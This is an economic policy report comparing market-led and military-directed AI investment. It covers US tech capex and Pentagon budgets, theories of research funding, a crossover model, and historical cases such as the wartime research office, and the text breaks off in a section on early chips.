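# Market or Military Allocation of AI Investment: Effects on Capability, Military Use and the Balance Between Countries

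## The two ways of allocating AI investment and how to compare them

Investment in artificial intelligence (AI) pays for chips, data centres, electricity and the people who design and train AI systems. In the United States, private firms and their investors make most of the decisions about where that money goes, based on what they think customers will pay for. Governments also invest, often through their armed forces, whose needs differ from those of customers. Economists, officials and technology executives disagree about which approach works better and, less openly, about what counts as better.

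Under *market allocation*, private investors and firms decide where AI money, chips and staff go, based on expected commercial return. Under *military direction*, the state decides, with defence as its main purpose. Both definitions depend on who decides and why, not on who uses the product. An army that buys a chatbot on roughly the same terms as a bank is therefore a customer in a market. A health ministry that builds a data centre for hospitals fits neither definition, because the state is directing the investment but not for defence.

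The way Amazon explains its capital spending is a clear example of market reasoning. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reproduces remarks to investors in which the company's managers defended spending about $220 billion in 2026 by predicting that their cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years.

### Arrangements between the two

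Most real arrangements are mixed. Private AI laboratories that sell to armed forces are close to the market end. For example, the US military's GenAI.mil platform gives the whole Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) access to commercial models from American labs, according to the department's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). The state only chose to buy what the labs had already decided to build. Government purchasing (procurement) can still steer what firms build, because they start designing for a buyer once it is big enough and its specifications are detailed enough.

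State investment funds are a step further along the scale. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital lends to companies in industries that matter to defence. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes $20.0 billion to support those loans and $1.0 billion for a new fund that would take ownership stakes in fields including AI hardware. Officials choose the industries, and private investors decide whether to invest too. The hope is that public spending will increase private spending on the same thing (*crowding in*), but the standard worry is that it will reduce it (*crowding out*). China's state funds are at about the same point on the scale, though many have aims that are more industrial than military.

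At a defence research agency such as the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), officials choose the problem and pay university and company scientists to work on it. The Defense Innovation Unit, another Pentagon office, instead looks for *dual-use* technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, and tries to get them into service quickly.

Under compelled production, factories stay in private hands, but their owners no longer have full control over what they produce. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a US president require firms to fill government orders before all others. The act also funds voluntary measures, so budget figures for it can be misread as spending on compulsion. The $23.6 billion that the Pentagon requested under the act for 2027 would go to loans, purchase commitments and similar voluntary incentives.

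A state-run project is at the far end of the range. The government owns the facilities, employs or contracts the staff and sets the goal, as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb. The closest item in the current US budget is a request for $46.0 billion for government-owned AI computing centres. Under that plan, the government would own the computers but still get its most capable models from private labs.

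### Five results

*Frontier* progress is how fast the most capable AI systems at a given time improve. A new capability doesn't help an army until soldiers use it, so the comparison also needs the *adoption lag*, the time between a capability existing and armed forces using it in operations. The lag depends partly on the *usable share*, the part of a commercial capability that armed forces can use without new development. For drafting reports, the usable share is nearly everything. An American official told CNN that the AI at US Special Operations Command was "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", as Matthew Petti recounts in Reason, a libertarian magazine. The usable share of an office chatbot is much smaller for steering a drone while an enemy jams its radio.

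Effects on economic growth take longer to appear. Economists usually measure what research adds to an economy by *productivity*, or output per unit of labour and capital. They look especially for *spillovers*, the benefits to firms, sectors or countries that did not pay for the research. For example, a better chip invented in a military laboratory may eventually make car factories more efficient, but if the chip is secret, that benefit may take decades to arrive or never arrive at all.

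Spillovers also affect the distribution of AI capability between countries. Firms sell abroad to win customers, and some release *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An army normally wants to keep its advantage to itself. The US and Indian governments, for example, would probably disagree about whether a wide spread of capability is good.

Safety covers accidents, misuse and the loss of human control over AI systems. A short adoption lag, which is an advantage when comparing speed, may make AI use less safe. Petti relates another CNN report, in which someone at Special Operations Command used a chatbot to help write a report about a Chinese ship carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. US forces nearly attacked the ship before they realised that the chatbot had misled the official. A longer lag might have prevented this if someone had used the extra time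 for testing.

A country can lead on one of these results and trail on another. American firms build the most capable AI systems, yet US military operations in 2026 exposed "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies", according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, since the committee was referring to new technology in general, did not rank the United States against other countries, and was arguing for more money. Still, one would expect this sort of gap, because firms looking for customers advanced the frontier while a government buying process determined how quickly AI reached military units.

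### What the United States spends

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta together plan capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, by Fitzgerald's tally of their October forecasts. Their 2025 total was about $410 billion, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

These totals are an imperfect measure of AI investment. They include everything long-lived that the firms buy, anywhere in the world, whether or not it is for AI. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion, and Amazon also has a retail and delivery business to equip. The totals leave out researchers' salaries, electricity bills and most of what the firms have promised to pay later. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. They also leave out spending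 by labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, though those labs rent much of their *compute*, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, from the same four companies.

Fitzgerald's figures show two constraints on market allocation. The investment has to pay for itself fairly soon, because about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. Spending on this scale also depends on investors believing in the return, because it leaves the firms with less cash. The four firms' combined free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) fell by 70% in a year, to $62.4 billion, and was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter.

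The defence budget is larger than the four companies' planned capital spending. The Department of War reports that $1,009.1 billion was enacted for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, and it requested $1,450.0 billion for 2027. (The $1.5 trillion in most headlines includes defence work in other departments, chiefly on nuclear warheads.) These budgets also cover wages, fuel and barracks repairs, so a fairer match for capital spending is the part of the 2027 request that would buy or develop equipment. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) puts that part at $756.8 billion, about as much as the four companies plan to invest in a year.

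Only a small part of the Pentagon's money goes to AI, and the budget lines are hard to interpret. For 2026, the Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) lists $13.4 billion for "autonomous and remotely operated systems" but has no separate line for AI among its headline investments. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* reports that $9.4 billion of that sum was for uncrewed aircraft, some of which fly themselves and some of which are piloted remotely. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) shows how widely the money was scattered, which hardly suggests central direction.

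The 2027 request was far bigger.

| Item | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Four firms' capital spending, 2025 | about $410 billion | Servers, buildings and other long-lived assets, worldwide, not only for AI |
| Four firms' capital spending, planned for 2026 | $720–740 billion | The same |
| Defence department budget, 2026, enacted | $1,009.1 billion | All the department's functions, including pay |
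| Defence department budget, 2027, requested | $1,450.0 billion | The same; $350.0 billion depends on a separate bill |
| Autonomous systems, 2026, requested | $13.4 billion | Mostly uncrewed aircraft |
| Autonomous systems, 2027, requested | $54.0 billion | Drones for air, land and sea, with production capacity; $39.2 billion depends on the separate bill |
| AI and joint command networks, 2027, requested | $58.5 billion | $46.0 billion for computing centres, which depends on the separate bill |

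Of the $58.5 billion, $6.8 billion would go to fitting existing AI, some of it commercial, into military systems, $2.3 billion to two command and targeting networks, and $2.2 billion to research on AI methods. The $53.6 billion Drone Dominance programme, which overlaps with the autonomy line, includes $14.4 billion for defences against drones, $13.5 billion for logistics, such as leased sites and containers, and $4.5 billion for software that lets machines operate together.

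Most of this money depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority, and may never arrive. By late October, officials were working on a total closer to $1.1 trillion, according to *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request* (Rainey, 2026). The Pentagon had sought $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group, all but $1 billion of it outside the base budget (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the Senate's draft, *Defense, 2027*, includes an extra $3 billion for that group.

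If the AI and autonomy lines do not overlap, they add up to $112.5 billion, and the four firms' planned capital spending is six or seven times as large. Without the $85.2 billion in the table that depends on the separate bill, $27.3 billion remains, and the ratio rises to about 27 to 1. The autonomy line would then be $14.8 billion, only slightly above the $13.4 billion requested a year earlier. Neither ratio compares like with like, because the firms mostly build general-purpose computing while the military request includes a lot of aircraft. On either ratio, though, the United States is a case of market allocation with a military customer, and the 2027 request was an attempt to shift it some way towards military direction.

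### Three positions

Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska hold that markets waste engineering talent on consumer products. Karp is chief executive of Palantir, a data analytics company with large military contracts, and Zamiska is its head of corporate affairs. In *The Technological Republic* (2025) they argue that American engineers once worked with the state on technologies that secured the West's position, and that Silicon Valley then turned to online advertising and social media. UTS's *Palintir CEO talks morals* (2025), a review from an Australian university, lists dating apps and online sales platforms among their targets. They would keep the market but, in a passage quoted by Econlib, call for reconciling it with "some form of collective experience and endeavor". Palantir would gain from the change they recommend, which is a reason to check their argument but does not refute it. The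 Scholar's Stage's *Book Notes* makes a more damaging complaint, that Karp and Zamiska never explain what gave the earlier engineers their sense of duty. Without that explanation, it is hard to know whether a state could win such people back with contracts or would need something much stronger. The chatbots now in military use also began as products for the general public, which is awkward for their argument.

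Petti sees the opposite kind of waste, in which military money draws firms away from consumers. His article reviews *Valley of Death*, a book by the journalist Sharon Weinberger, and the evidence he takes from it is mostly testimony. The venture capitalist Clayton Williams told Weinberger that all his drone companies were trying to sell delivery services to Walmart five years ago, and that they now get 90% of their revenue from the military. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, expects soldiers to wear augmented-reality displays before consumers do. But one investor's portfolio can't establish what consumers lost, because delivery drones may not have been finding buyers, and the firms might have closed without the Pentagon's money. Diversion is also much less plausible for the companies that together invest over $700 billion a year than for a drone start-up, for which the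 Pentagon may be the best customer available. The military's 2025 deals with leading AI developers were worth only $200 million each.

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, holds that states open new fields and markets then develop them. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) she traced the internet, satellite navigation, touchscreens and the voice assistant Siri to public money, much of it from US defence agencies, and argued that private investors arrived after the state had funded the riskiest years. If she is right, which way of allocating investment is better depends on how mature the technology is. Her argument only partly supports military direction, because she also credits civilian agencies, including those that fund medical research. A defence budget can also grow without funding more of the early research she has in mind. The Department of War's 2027 request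 would raise total spending by 44% while cutting science and technology from $27.8 billion to $25.7 billion, which the department attributes partly to one-off money in 2026. Basic research would drop from $2.4 billion to $2.1 billion.

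## What economic theory predicts

The American economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow developed the standard economic argument for public research around 1960. They wanted the state to fund research that markets do not. Mazzucato rejects that role as too small and wants the state to create new markets as well. The case for markets is older and comes from a dispute about central planning.

### The case for markets

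*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that decisions about resources should be made by the people on the spot, with prices to coordinate them. Using resources well depends partly on knowing particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle this week. The people who know these circumstances could never report them all to a central planner, and the reports would soon be out of date. Hayek argued that prices instead pass on the little that each person needs to know. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, though hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

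If hospitals find a valuable use for AI, they bid for computing time and its price rises. The higher price leads other users to cut back on less valuable uses and cloud companies to build more data centres, without any official having to learn what the hospitals discovered.

Hayek conceded that, for scientific knowledge, a group of experts "may be in the best position to command all the best knowledge available", although somebody would still have to choose the experts. His argument for markets is therefore stronger for deciding what AI should be used for than for deciding how to build a better model. It also raises problems for both military and market allocation when the user is an army. A drone crew that keeps losing its radio link has the local knowledge Hayek had in mind, but it has no money to bid with and has to send a request to a procurement office. That counts against a centralised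 defence ministry, but it gives no reason to think that a commercial laboratory would hear about the problem sooner.

Another argument for markets is that they let several approaches compete. At the start of a research effort nobody can tell which approach will work, so it makes sense to try many and drop the worse ones as results come in. Rival firms with different hunches provide that variety without anyone planning it. Nelson (2006) writes in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* that inventors often fail even to imagine the path that events eventually take, so they can't give it a probability, and that fast progress needs many people with competing ideas.

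Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, accepted that variety is valuable but saw a problem with leaving it to the market. Researchers should know the results of all previous steps to choose the next one well, but rival firms have good reason to hide their results. On this reasoning, a single funder that ran parallel projects and shared their findings might do better than a market.

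Arrow also gave a reason to prefer rivals to a monopoly. Suppose an invention makes a product cheaper to produce. A monopolist that earns profit P before the invention and P′ after it gains only P′ − P. An outside inventor who licenses a big enough improvement to a competitive industry can collect P′ in royalties, and he has no old profit to lose. Smaller improvements earn lower royalties, but these still exceed the monopolist's gain. The proof sets aside the difficulty of collecting royalties, which Arrow thought was severe. In AI, the argument counts against a state choosing one national champion, and equally against a market in which one laboratory is far ahead of the others.

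The remaining argument is that under market allocation, customers pay for a better model and the firm spends part of the revenue on chips and researchers, which make the next model better still. A state programme has no such loop, since its money comes from taxes and depends on the legislature's approval. If the loop works, the frontier should advance faster under market allocation the longer it runs.

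But this loop expands capacity only if reinvestment exceeds depreciation, which is heavy when servers last about six years. A bad year for sales also means less money for research, while a government can keep spending through a slump. And companies earn revenue mostly by building what customers want, which may be of little use to an army.

### The case for the state

According to the Nelson–Arrow argument, firms do less research than would be best for society. Research produces knowledge that costs very little to share, but a firm keeps only part of the benefit because rivals copy its results and its staff change jobs. The firm invests only as long as its own return covers the cost, so it leaves out research whose benefits go mostly to others.

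Arrow's example was the discovery that a certain metal resists high heat. To collect the discovery's full value, its owner would have to charge everyone who used the metal for its heat resistance and everyone who tested related metals because of it. No patent system could track all these uses. Selling the information is also hard, because buyers can't judge what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. The gap between what a discovery is worth and what its owner can collect is largest in basic research, whose results are mainly useful for further research.

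The loss may also grow over time. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) describes a line of growth theory in which invention means combining existing ideas. Each new idea greatly increases the number of possible combinations, so when a firm keeps an idea to itself, everyone else may lose more as the stock of knowledge grows.

Risk makes firms even more reluctant to fund research. Nobody will insure a research project, because insurance against failure would give the researcher less reason to succeed. Arrow thought the best a private economy can do is to have large corporations run many projects, each small compared with the firm's net revenue, so that successes cover failures. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta no longer fit that description very well now that their free cash flow is negative.

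One reply to the Nelson–Arrow argument is that firms do a great deal of research anyway. *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts US private research spending at $463 billion a year and public spending at $138 billion. It still concludes that the total is well below the best level, and the Nelson–Arrow argument is consistent with firms doing some research, just too little. Terence Kealey went much further in a 1996 book, arguing that science would do better without government support. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes his reading of the history as wide but selective.

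The argument supports public research in general but military research only in part, which is the more serious difficulty for this report's comparison. Arrow argued that firms do too little research and also restrict the use of their findings by charging for them or hiding them. A public agency that publishes its results addresses both problems. A classified military programme addresses the first but may worsen the second, because civilian firms can't obtain classified results even by paying for them. Nelson originally preferred universities and public laboratories to business ones for basic research because they were more inclined to publish.

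Nelson has since corrected his 1959 paper on two points. He had assumed that nobody could patent the results of basic research, but it turned out that many people could. Until he studied the transistor, he had also thought that basic researchers were uninterested in applications. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories, which belonged to a telephone company, had built an amplifier that worked, though not in the way they predicted. Trying to explain the difference led Shockley to the theoretical work for which he shared a Nobel Prize. Practice can therefore come before theory, and can do so inside a private company, so it is too simple to say that the state does the science and firms make the products.

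A separate argument for the state is that defence is what economists call a *public good*. A missile shield over a city protects all residents, whether or not they paid for it, and covering one more resident takes nothing away from the others. Each resident therefore does best to let the neighbours pay, and a firm that tried to sell the protection to individual residents would go out of business.

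The state therefore has to pay for defence and decide how much to have. It does not follow that the state should direct research, because an army can buy lorries and chatbots that firms developed for other customers. The public-good argument is strongest for equipment that no civilian would pay to develop, such as drone guidance that works under radio jamming. The state has only a modest amount of development to fund if the military can use a large share of commercial AI, but it has to pay to develop most of what it fields if that share is small.

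### Limits on both

Both cases assume that more money leads to more research. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that a good part of the money leads to higher salaries instead, because most research spending goes on pay and the number of scientists responds slowly to what they earn. When the US government spent more on research, wages rose, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who often worked on defence. Mining and civil engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, saw no such rise, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article that drew on the study. Goolsbee reckoned that conventional estimates of research policy's effects could be 30 to 50% too high as a result. Private firms also had to pay the higher wages, so public funding crowded out some private research, even at firms without government contracts.

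Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, made the same point using an identity in which research spending E equals the number of researchers N times their wage w. If N is fixed, an increase in E only raises w. He calculated that spending an extra 1% of US output on research, then about $100 billion a year, would require some 500,000 more workers at $200,000 each, and asked where they would come from. He proposed training more scientists and engineers before subsidising firms to hire them.

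This limit applies to private booms as well. When AI firms bid up salaries, defence laboratories have to pay more to hire, and vice versa. The limit probably matters less for AI than for the aerospace projects in Goolsbee's data, because much AI spending goes on chips and buildings, and factories can make more chips given a few years. But few people can design frontier systems, and a military project would have to hire most of its designers from commercial laboratories.

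By contrast, the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of public support for computing research, argues that public research can crowd in private investment. Open, exploratory research shows firms where to look, which makes their own research more productive and so more worth paying for. This effect depends on openness, which a military sponsor may not allow.

Military direction also has the problem of a single buyer. Charles Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, described this problem in a comment printed with Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, the Army Air Corps announced roughly what kind of aircraft it wanted, and companies built prototypes with their own money. Only the winner got a production contract, and the other companies lost what they had spent. By about 1960, developing an aircraft or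 missile cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion, so companies competed with drawings instead. This gave them a strong incentive to promise too much, and the Air Force tended to favour the more optimistic proposals. Competition ended once the Air Force picked a winner, and it then had to supervise the company closely because it was paying the company's costs plus a fee. For very important programmes it sometimes funded two designs, as with the Atlas and Titan missiles, but that was expensive.

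Commercial AI has brought back something like the older arrangement. Several laboratories build general-purpose models at their own expense because other customers will pay for them, and the Pentagon chooses among the finished products. The Pentagon doesn't have this advantage when it needs something only a military would buy.

State projects can also be hard to stop. The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that state firms in socialist economies rarely went bankrupt because the government covered their losses, and that managers who expected a rescue took less care over costs. He called this a *soft budget constraint*. Each rescue can look sensible. Once a government has spent $10 billion on a laboratory, another $2 billion to finish it may seem cheap, and the laboratory's managers can predict this from the start.

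It is also hard to punish the officials responsible for a failed project, because the project may have been a good bet. Wallsten argues in *The R&D Boondoggle* that a government should reward programme managers for backing socially useful projects, but not for backing those that firms would have pursued anyway, and that this would be difficult in practice. The difference between governments and private investors is one of degree, since governments sometimes cut their losses and investors sometimes keep bad projects going for years, though investors eventually run out of their own money.

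### How demand steers research

The arguments so far concern how much research gets done and how well, but the subject of the research also matters. Nelson (1959) surveyed the early literature in *The Economics of Invention* and stressed that perceived profit strongly motivates invention, with demand and cost as major influences. In a 2002 paper on directed technical change, Daron Acemoglu turned the idea into a formal model and used it to study, among other things, why inventors sometimes design machines for skilled workers and sometimes for unskilled ones.

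In Acemoglu's model, the profit from inventing for a group of users depends on the size of the group and the price of what it produces. Size matters because an invention costs about the same to develop whether a thousand people use it or a million. Price matters because a tool that helps produce more of something is worth more when that product is scarce and expensive. These effects can favor different groups. The size effect tends to be stronger when buyers can easily switch from one product to another, and the price effect when they can't.

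Market size favours civilian uses of AI. The four largest American investors plan to spend several times what the Pentagon has requested for AI and autonomy, so one would expect commercial research to concentrate on office work and programming. But an army under attack will pay a high price for drone guidance, because office software can't replace it. A state can therefore steer research by promising large orders, without taking charge of any laboratory.

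It also means the usable share can change. The share may fall if commercial firms move towards consumer products, and it may rise if they start designing with military orders in mind.

### A crossover model

The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate how long a military might have to wait before market allocation served it better than state direction. It combines frontier growth, the adoption lag and the usable share in one formula.

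Both paths start with frontier capability at 1. Under market allocation the frontier grows at rate g, so after t years it stands at exp(gt). Armed forces are using what existed L years earlier, and only a share s of it is any use to them. Their capability is therefore

s·exp(g(t − L)).

Under military direction the frontier grows at rate g′ and the lag is L′. The state designs for military use from the start, so the usable share is 1 and military capability is

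exp(g′(t − L′)).

The market path overtakes when the two are equal. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln s + g(t − L) = g′(t − L′),

and collecting the terms in t gives the crossover time:

t* = (gL − g′L′ − ln s)/(g − g′).

If g = 0.5 and g′ = 0.3, growth is about 65% and 35% a year. With a market lag of two years, a military lag of half a year and a usable share of 0.8, the numerator is 1 − 0.15 + 0.22, or about 1.07. Dividing by g − g′ = 0.2 gives 5.4 years. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

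| Change from the first case | Years until the market path overtakes |
|---|---|
| None | 5.4 |
| Market lag L falls from 2 years to 1 | 2.9 |
| Usable share s falls from 0.8 to 0.1 | 15.8 |
| State-directed growth g′ rises from 0.3 to 0.4 | 10.2 |
| State-directed growth g′ rises to 0.45 | 20.0 |
| State-directed growth g′ rises to 0.5, equal to g | Never |

Cutting the market lag by one year brings the crossover forward by two and a half years, because the army gains a year of fast growth and the rival path is growing more slowly. This matters for policy because the government's buying process accounts for much of the lag. If the government could buy commercial AI within half a year, as quickly as it adopts its own AI, the crossover would come after 1.6 years.

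Halving the usable share delays the crossover by about three and a half years. So an army might sensibly rely on the market for drafting reports but pay for its own research on drone guidance, where the usable share is probably smaller, even if g and g′ were the same for both.

The starting point also matters. A new state laboratory in the United States today would begin behind the private ones unless it took over their models and staff. If it began at half their capability, the market path would overtake the state path about three and a half years sooner.

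The market path overtakes the military path only if g is larger than g′. If the two are equal, the military path keeps a constant lead, at about 2.6 times the level of the market path with these lags and this usable share. If g′ is larger, the lead keeps growing. Theory can't settle which is larger. Hayek's argument, competition and reinvested revenue are reasons to expect g > g′, while uncaptured benefits and the duplication of secret work are reasons to expect the opposite, at least for basic research. The formula also treats g and g′ as independent, but Goolsbee's result suggests they aren't, because a military project that hired away the best commercial researchers would raise g′ and lower g. Testing whether g is larger than g′ requires evidence on how fast each kind of programme has advanced.

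Knowing the correct value of t* would not be enough for a government to choose a path. A state that expects a war in three years may prefer the path that is ahead in year three, regardless of which is ahead in year six. The model also omits adversaries, whose choices are the main subject of the models of racing between states.

### Military spending in a growth model

Two formal studies go further than this, though neither is about AI. Chakraborty (2026), in *The Economics of War*, asks what military spending does to long-run economic growth. In his model, output depends on the stock of productive capital, and people invest a fixed share of whatever the military does not take. Write m for military spending as a share of output, σ for the share of civilian income that people invest, A₀ for the output that a unit of capital yields with no military spending, and δ for depreciation. Then

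growth = −δ + σ(1 − m)·A₀(1 + φm − χm²).

Military spending appears twice. The factor (1 − m) represents crowding out, since higher military spending leaves less to invest. The last bracket represents the effect on productivity. In it, φ represents the technological benefits of defence research, and χ represents the losses from secrecy and from diverting scientists. These losses grow with the square of m.

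Chakraborty sets σ at 0.2, δ at 0.05, A₀ at 0.3, φ at 5 and χ at 60. With those values, an economy with no military grows at 1.0% a year. Growth peaks at about 1.4% when the military takes 3.2% of output. It falls back to 1.0% when the military's share is around 6.5%, and to 0.6% when the share is 8%.

The rise and fall in growth follows directly from the values of φ and χ. If a country with no military moves 1% of its output to the military, civilian investment falls by 1% and productivity rises by φ%. Growth therefore rises at first if φ is above 1 and falls from the start if φ is below 1. Chakraborty acknowledges choosing both values to produce a plausible hump instead of estimating them. The model clearly explains how military spending could first help and then harm growth, but it isn't evidence that this happens.

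In his war scenario, with values chosen to resemble the United States, military spending doubles from 3.5% to 7% of output and growth drops from about 3.5% to 2.4%. But nearly all of that drop comes from the one percentage point he adds for the destruction of capital. The doubling of military spending alone lowers growth by little more than a tenth of a percentage point.

The main limitation in applying this to the choice between markets and military direction is that m combines different kinds of military spending. Soldiers' pay and ammunition are included along with research, and commercial software that an army buys off the shelf is counted the same way as a weapon designed in a state laboratory. A government could shift a large sum from tanks to AI research without changing m.

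### A simulated entrepreneurial state

The other study, *Mission-Oriented Policies and the “Entrepreneurial State” at Work* (Dosi, Lamperti and colleagues, 2021), compares ways of supporting innovation. It uses an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many separate firms follow simple rules. Mazzucato is one of its five authors. This is the working-paper version of an article published in 2023.

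In the simulation, fifty firms make machines and other firms buy them to make consumer goods. Each machine maker spends a fixed share of its sales from the previous period on research. Spending more improves its chance of finding a new design, which may be better or worse than the old one. Firms can also copy each other. Very rarely, somebody makes a radical innovation, on the scale of electricity or the internet, which improves the whole range of designs that researchers can find.

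In the next simulations, the government spent 2.6% of output on one policy at a time. The results are averages over 200 runs. Without any policy, the economy grew by 2.68% per period.

| Policy | Growth compared with no policy | Rise in private research for each 1% rise in public spending |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies for firms' research | 1.10 times | 0.64% |
| Discount on buying new machines | 1.08 times (not statistically significant) | 0.07% |
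| State-owned machine maker | 1.27 times | 0.59% |
| National research laboratory | 1.55 times | 0.51% |
| State firm and laboratory, half the money each | 1.67 times | 1.33% |

The laboratory increased growth much more than subsidies did, and it reduced the government's deficit while subsidies increased it. But it was risky, because growth was about twice as volatile as with no policy, and in some runs the laboratory never found anything important and only increased the deficit. Dosi and colleagues conclude that direct policies are best at encouraging private research (crowding in), but their figures support this only for the two direct policies combined. Each on its own encouraged slightly less private research than subsidies did.

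The results depend mostly on two assumptions. First, the public laboratory's chance of a radical innovation depends on all the research that every firm has ever done, plus its own, while a private firm can draw only on its own past research and whatever the laboratory has added. The laboratory therefore starts with a large advantage by assumption. Second, the laboratory shares each radical discovery with everyone for free, while a private firm's discovery spreads only as rivals manage to copy it.

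The state-owned firm gets a similar benefit. The government rescues it if it fails, and it still puts all its profits into research. Kornai objected that managers who expect a rescue behave differently, but the simulation does not include this effect.

In the crossover model's terms, the laboratory is a case where state involvement produces faster growth. But private firms continue their own research throughout, so the state adds to market allocation without replacing it. Despite the title, the simulation has no missions, because it contains only one industry and there are no others for a mission to choose between. The laboratory is closer to a well-funded civilian science agency than to a defence ministry. To represent military direction, the simulation would have to let the laboratory classify its discoveries, which would remove the free sharing that makes it so valuable to everyone else.

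## Historical cases: wartime research, Cold War electronics and state AI programmes

Nobody kept an index of capability for radar or early computers, so we can't get values for g and g′ from history. We can answer rougher questions about each programme: who chose the projects, who the customer was, how soon armed forces had the result, what civilians got and, hardest of all, what would probably have happened otherwise.

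### The wartime research office

In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush and other leading scientists persuaded President Roosevelt to fund a committee for weapons research. A year later it became part of a larger agency under Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, count 2,254 OSRD contracts with 461 contractors, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight US patents, more than five times the share before the war or in recent decades.

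OSRD fits the definition of military direction, although scientists did much of the directing. They agreed priorities with the armed forces, and a project had to help win the current war. They therefore put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, which seemed more likely to be useful in a later war. OSRD had a greater shortage of researchers than of money, as one would expect from Romer's argument about scientists. It also greatly changed the mix of research that the market had produced. Radar made up 6.6% of OSRD's patents, compared with 0.2% of American patents between 1933 and 1940.

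The armed forces got results during the war, including microwave radar and mass-produced penicillin. OSRD had one office to advise on production and another to help get new equipment into the field, according to Gross and Sampat (2020), the working-paper version of the study. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) later estimated that its radar laboratory had advanced the field by 25 years in five, but the figure may be inflated because MIT was assessing its own laboratory. Some projects failed, such as the attempt to make penicillin synthetically.

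To find out what civilians got, Gross and Sampat divided American invention into clusters, each consisting of one technology area in one county. For each cluster they calculated an "OSRD rate", the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that OSRD had funded. They then estimated, for the years up to 1970,

ln(patents in year t) = βₜ · ln(OSRD rate) + cluster effect + year effect + error.

The cluster effect removes permanent differences, such as Boston always having had more inventors than most places. The year effect removes national ups and downs. βₜ then measures how much more patenting had grown since 1930 in clusters with a higher OSRD rate. It did not climb before 1940, as it would have if OSRD had simply picked places that were already on the rise. It jumped during the war, fell back when the war ended, and then rose until the data end in 1970.

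Gross and Sampat report that doubling a cluster's OSRD rate was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. By then, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD funding. Their tables treat each coefficient as the percentage gain from a doubling, which slightly overstates the gain. For example, their coefficient of 0.221 for patents without government funding in the late 1960s means a gain of about 17%. The extreme case is Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of MIT and Harvard, where communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to their prewar level, and by 1965 had risen to more than ten times that level.

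Jobs followed a similar pattern. In 1980, counties with OSRD patents had roughly 90% more employment in the matching electrical industries than counties without them. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on patents, because Gross and Sampat had no pre-war employment figures for comparison and could not tell new jobs from jobs that had moved.

Gross and Sampat conclude that the effect lasted because the war effort gathered enough skilled people and firms in one place to attract others, and that growth then sustained itself. Patents that cited OSRD inventions don't explain the lasting effect, and most of the growth came from firms that had never held an OSRD contract. Later government money doesn't explain it either, since the effect was similar in clusters that received a lot of it and in clusters that received little. In the terms of the previous section, the lasting growth is a large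 spillover from mostly applied research, whereas Nelson and Arrow expected the largest spillovers from basic research.

But the gains came entirely from counties that were already in the top 5% for patenting in the 1930s, and mostly from electronics. Clusters with little OSRD funding declined after the war, so some of the growth elsewhere was probably research that had moved. An international comparison suggests that some of the growth was new. In the technologies OSRD funded most heavily, patenting after the war grew over 50% more in the United States than in Britain and France, relative to technologies OSRD had not funded. War damage in Europe could explain part of that gap if electronics suffered more than other fields, but not if all fields suffered equally.

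These comparisons are between places that got more OSRD money and places that got less, so they don't show what the same physicists would have done for private employers. OSRD also closed after the war, many of its contracts let firms keep their patents, and researchers could take what they had learned into civilian work. The study is therefore evidence about a few years of military direction followed by decades in which private firms played a large part.

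### Military buyers of early chips

Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in 1947 while looking for better telephone switches. In *Anteing Up*, a RAND paper, Slomovic (1988) reports no evidence that military demand played a significant part.

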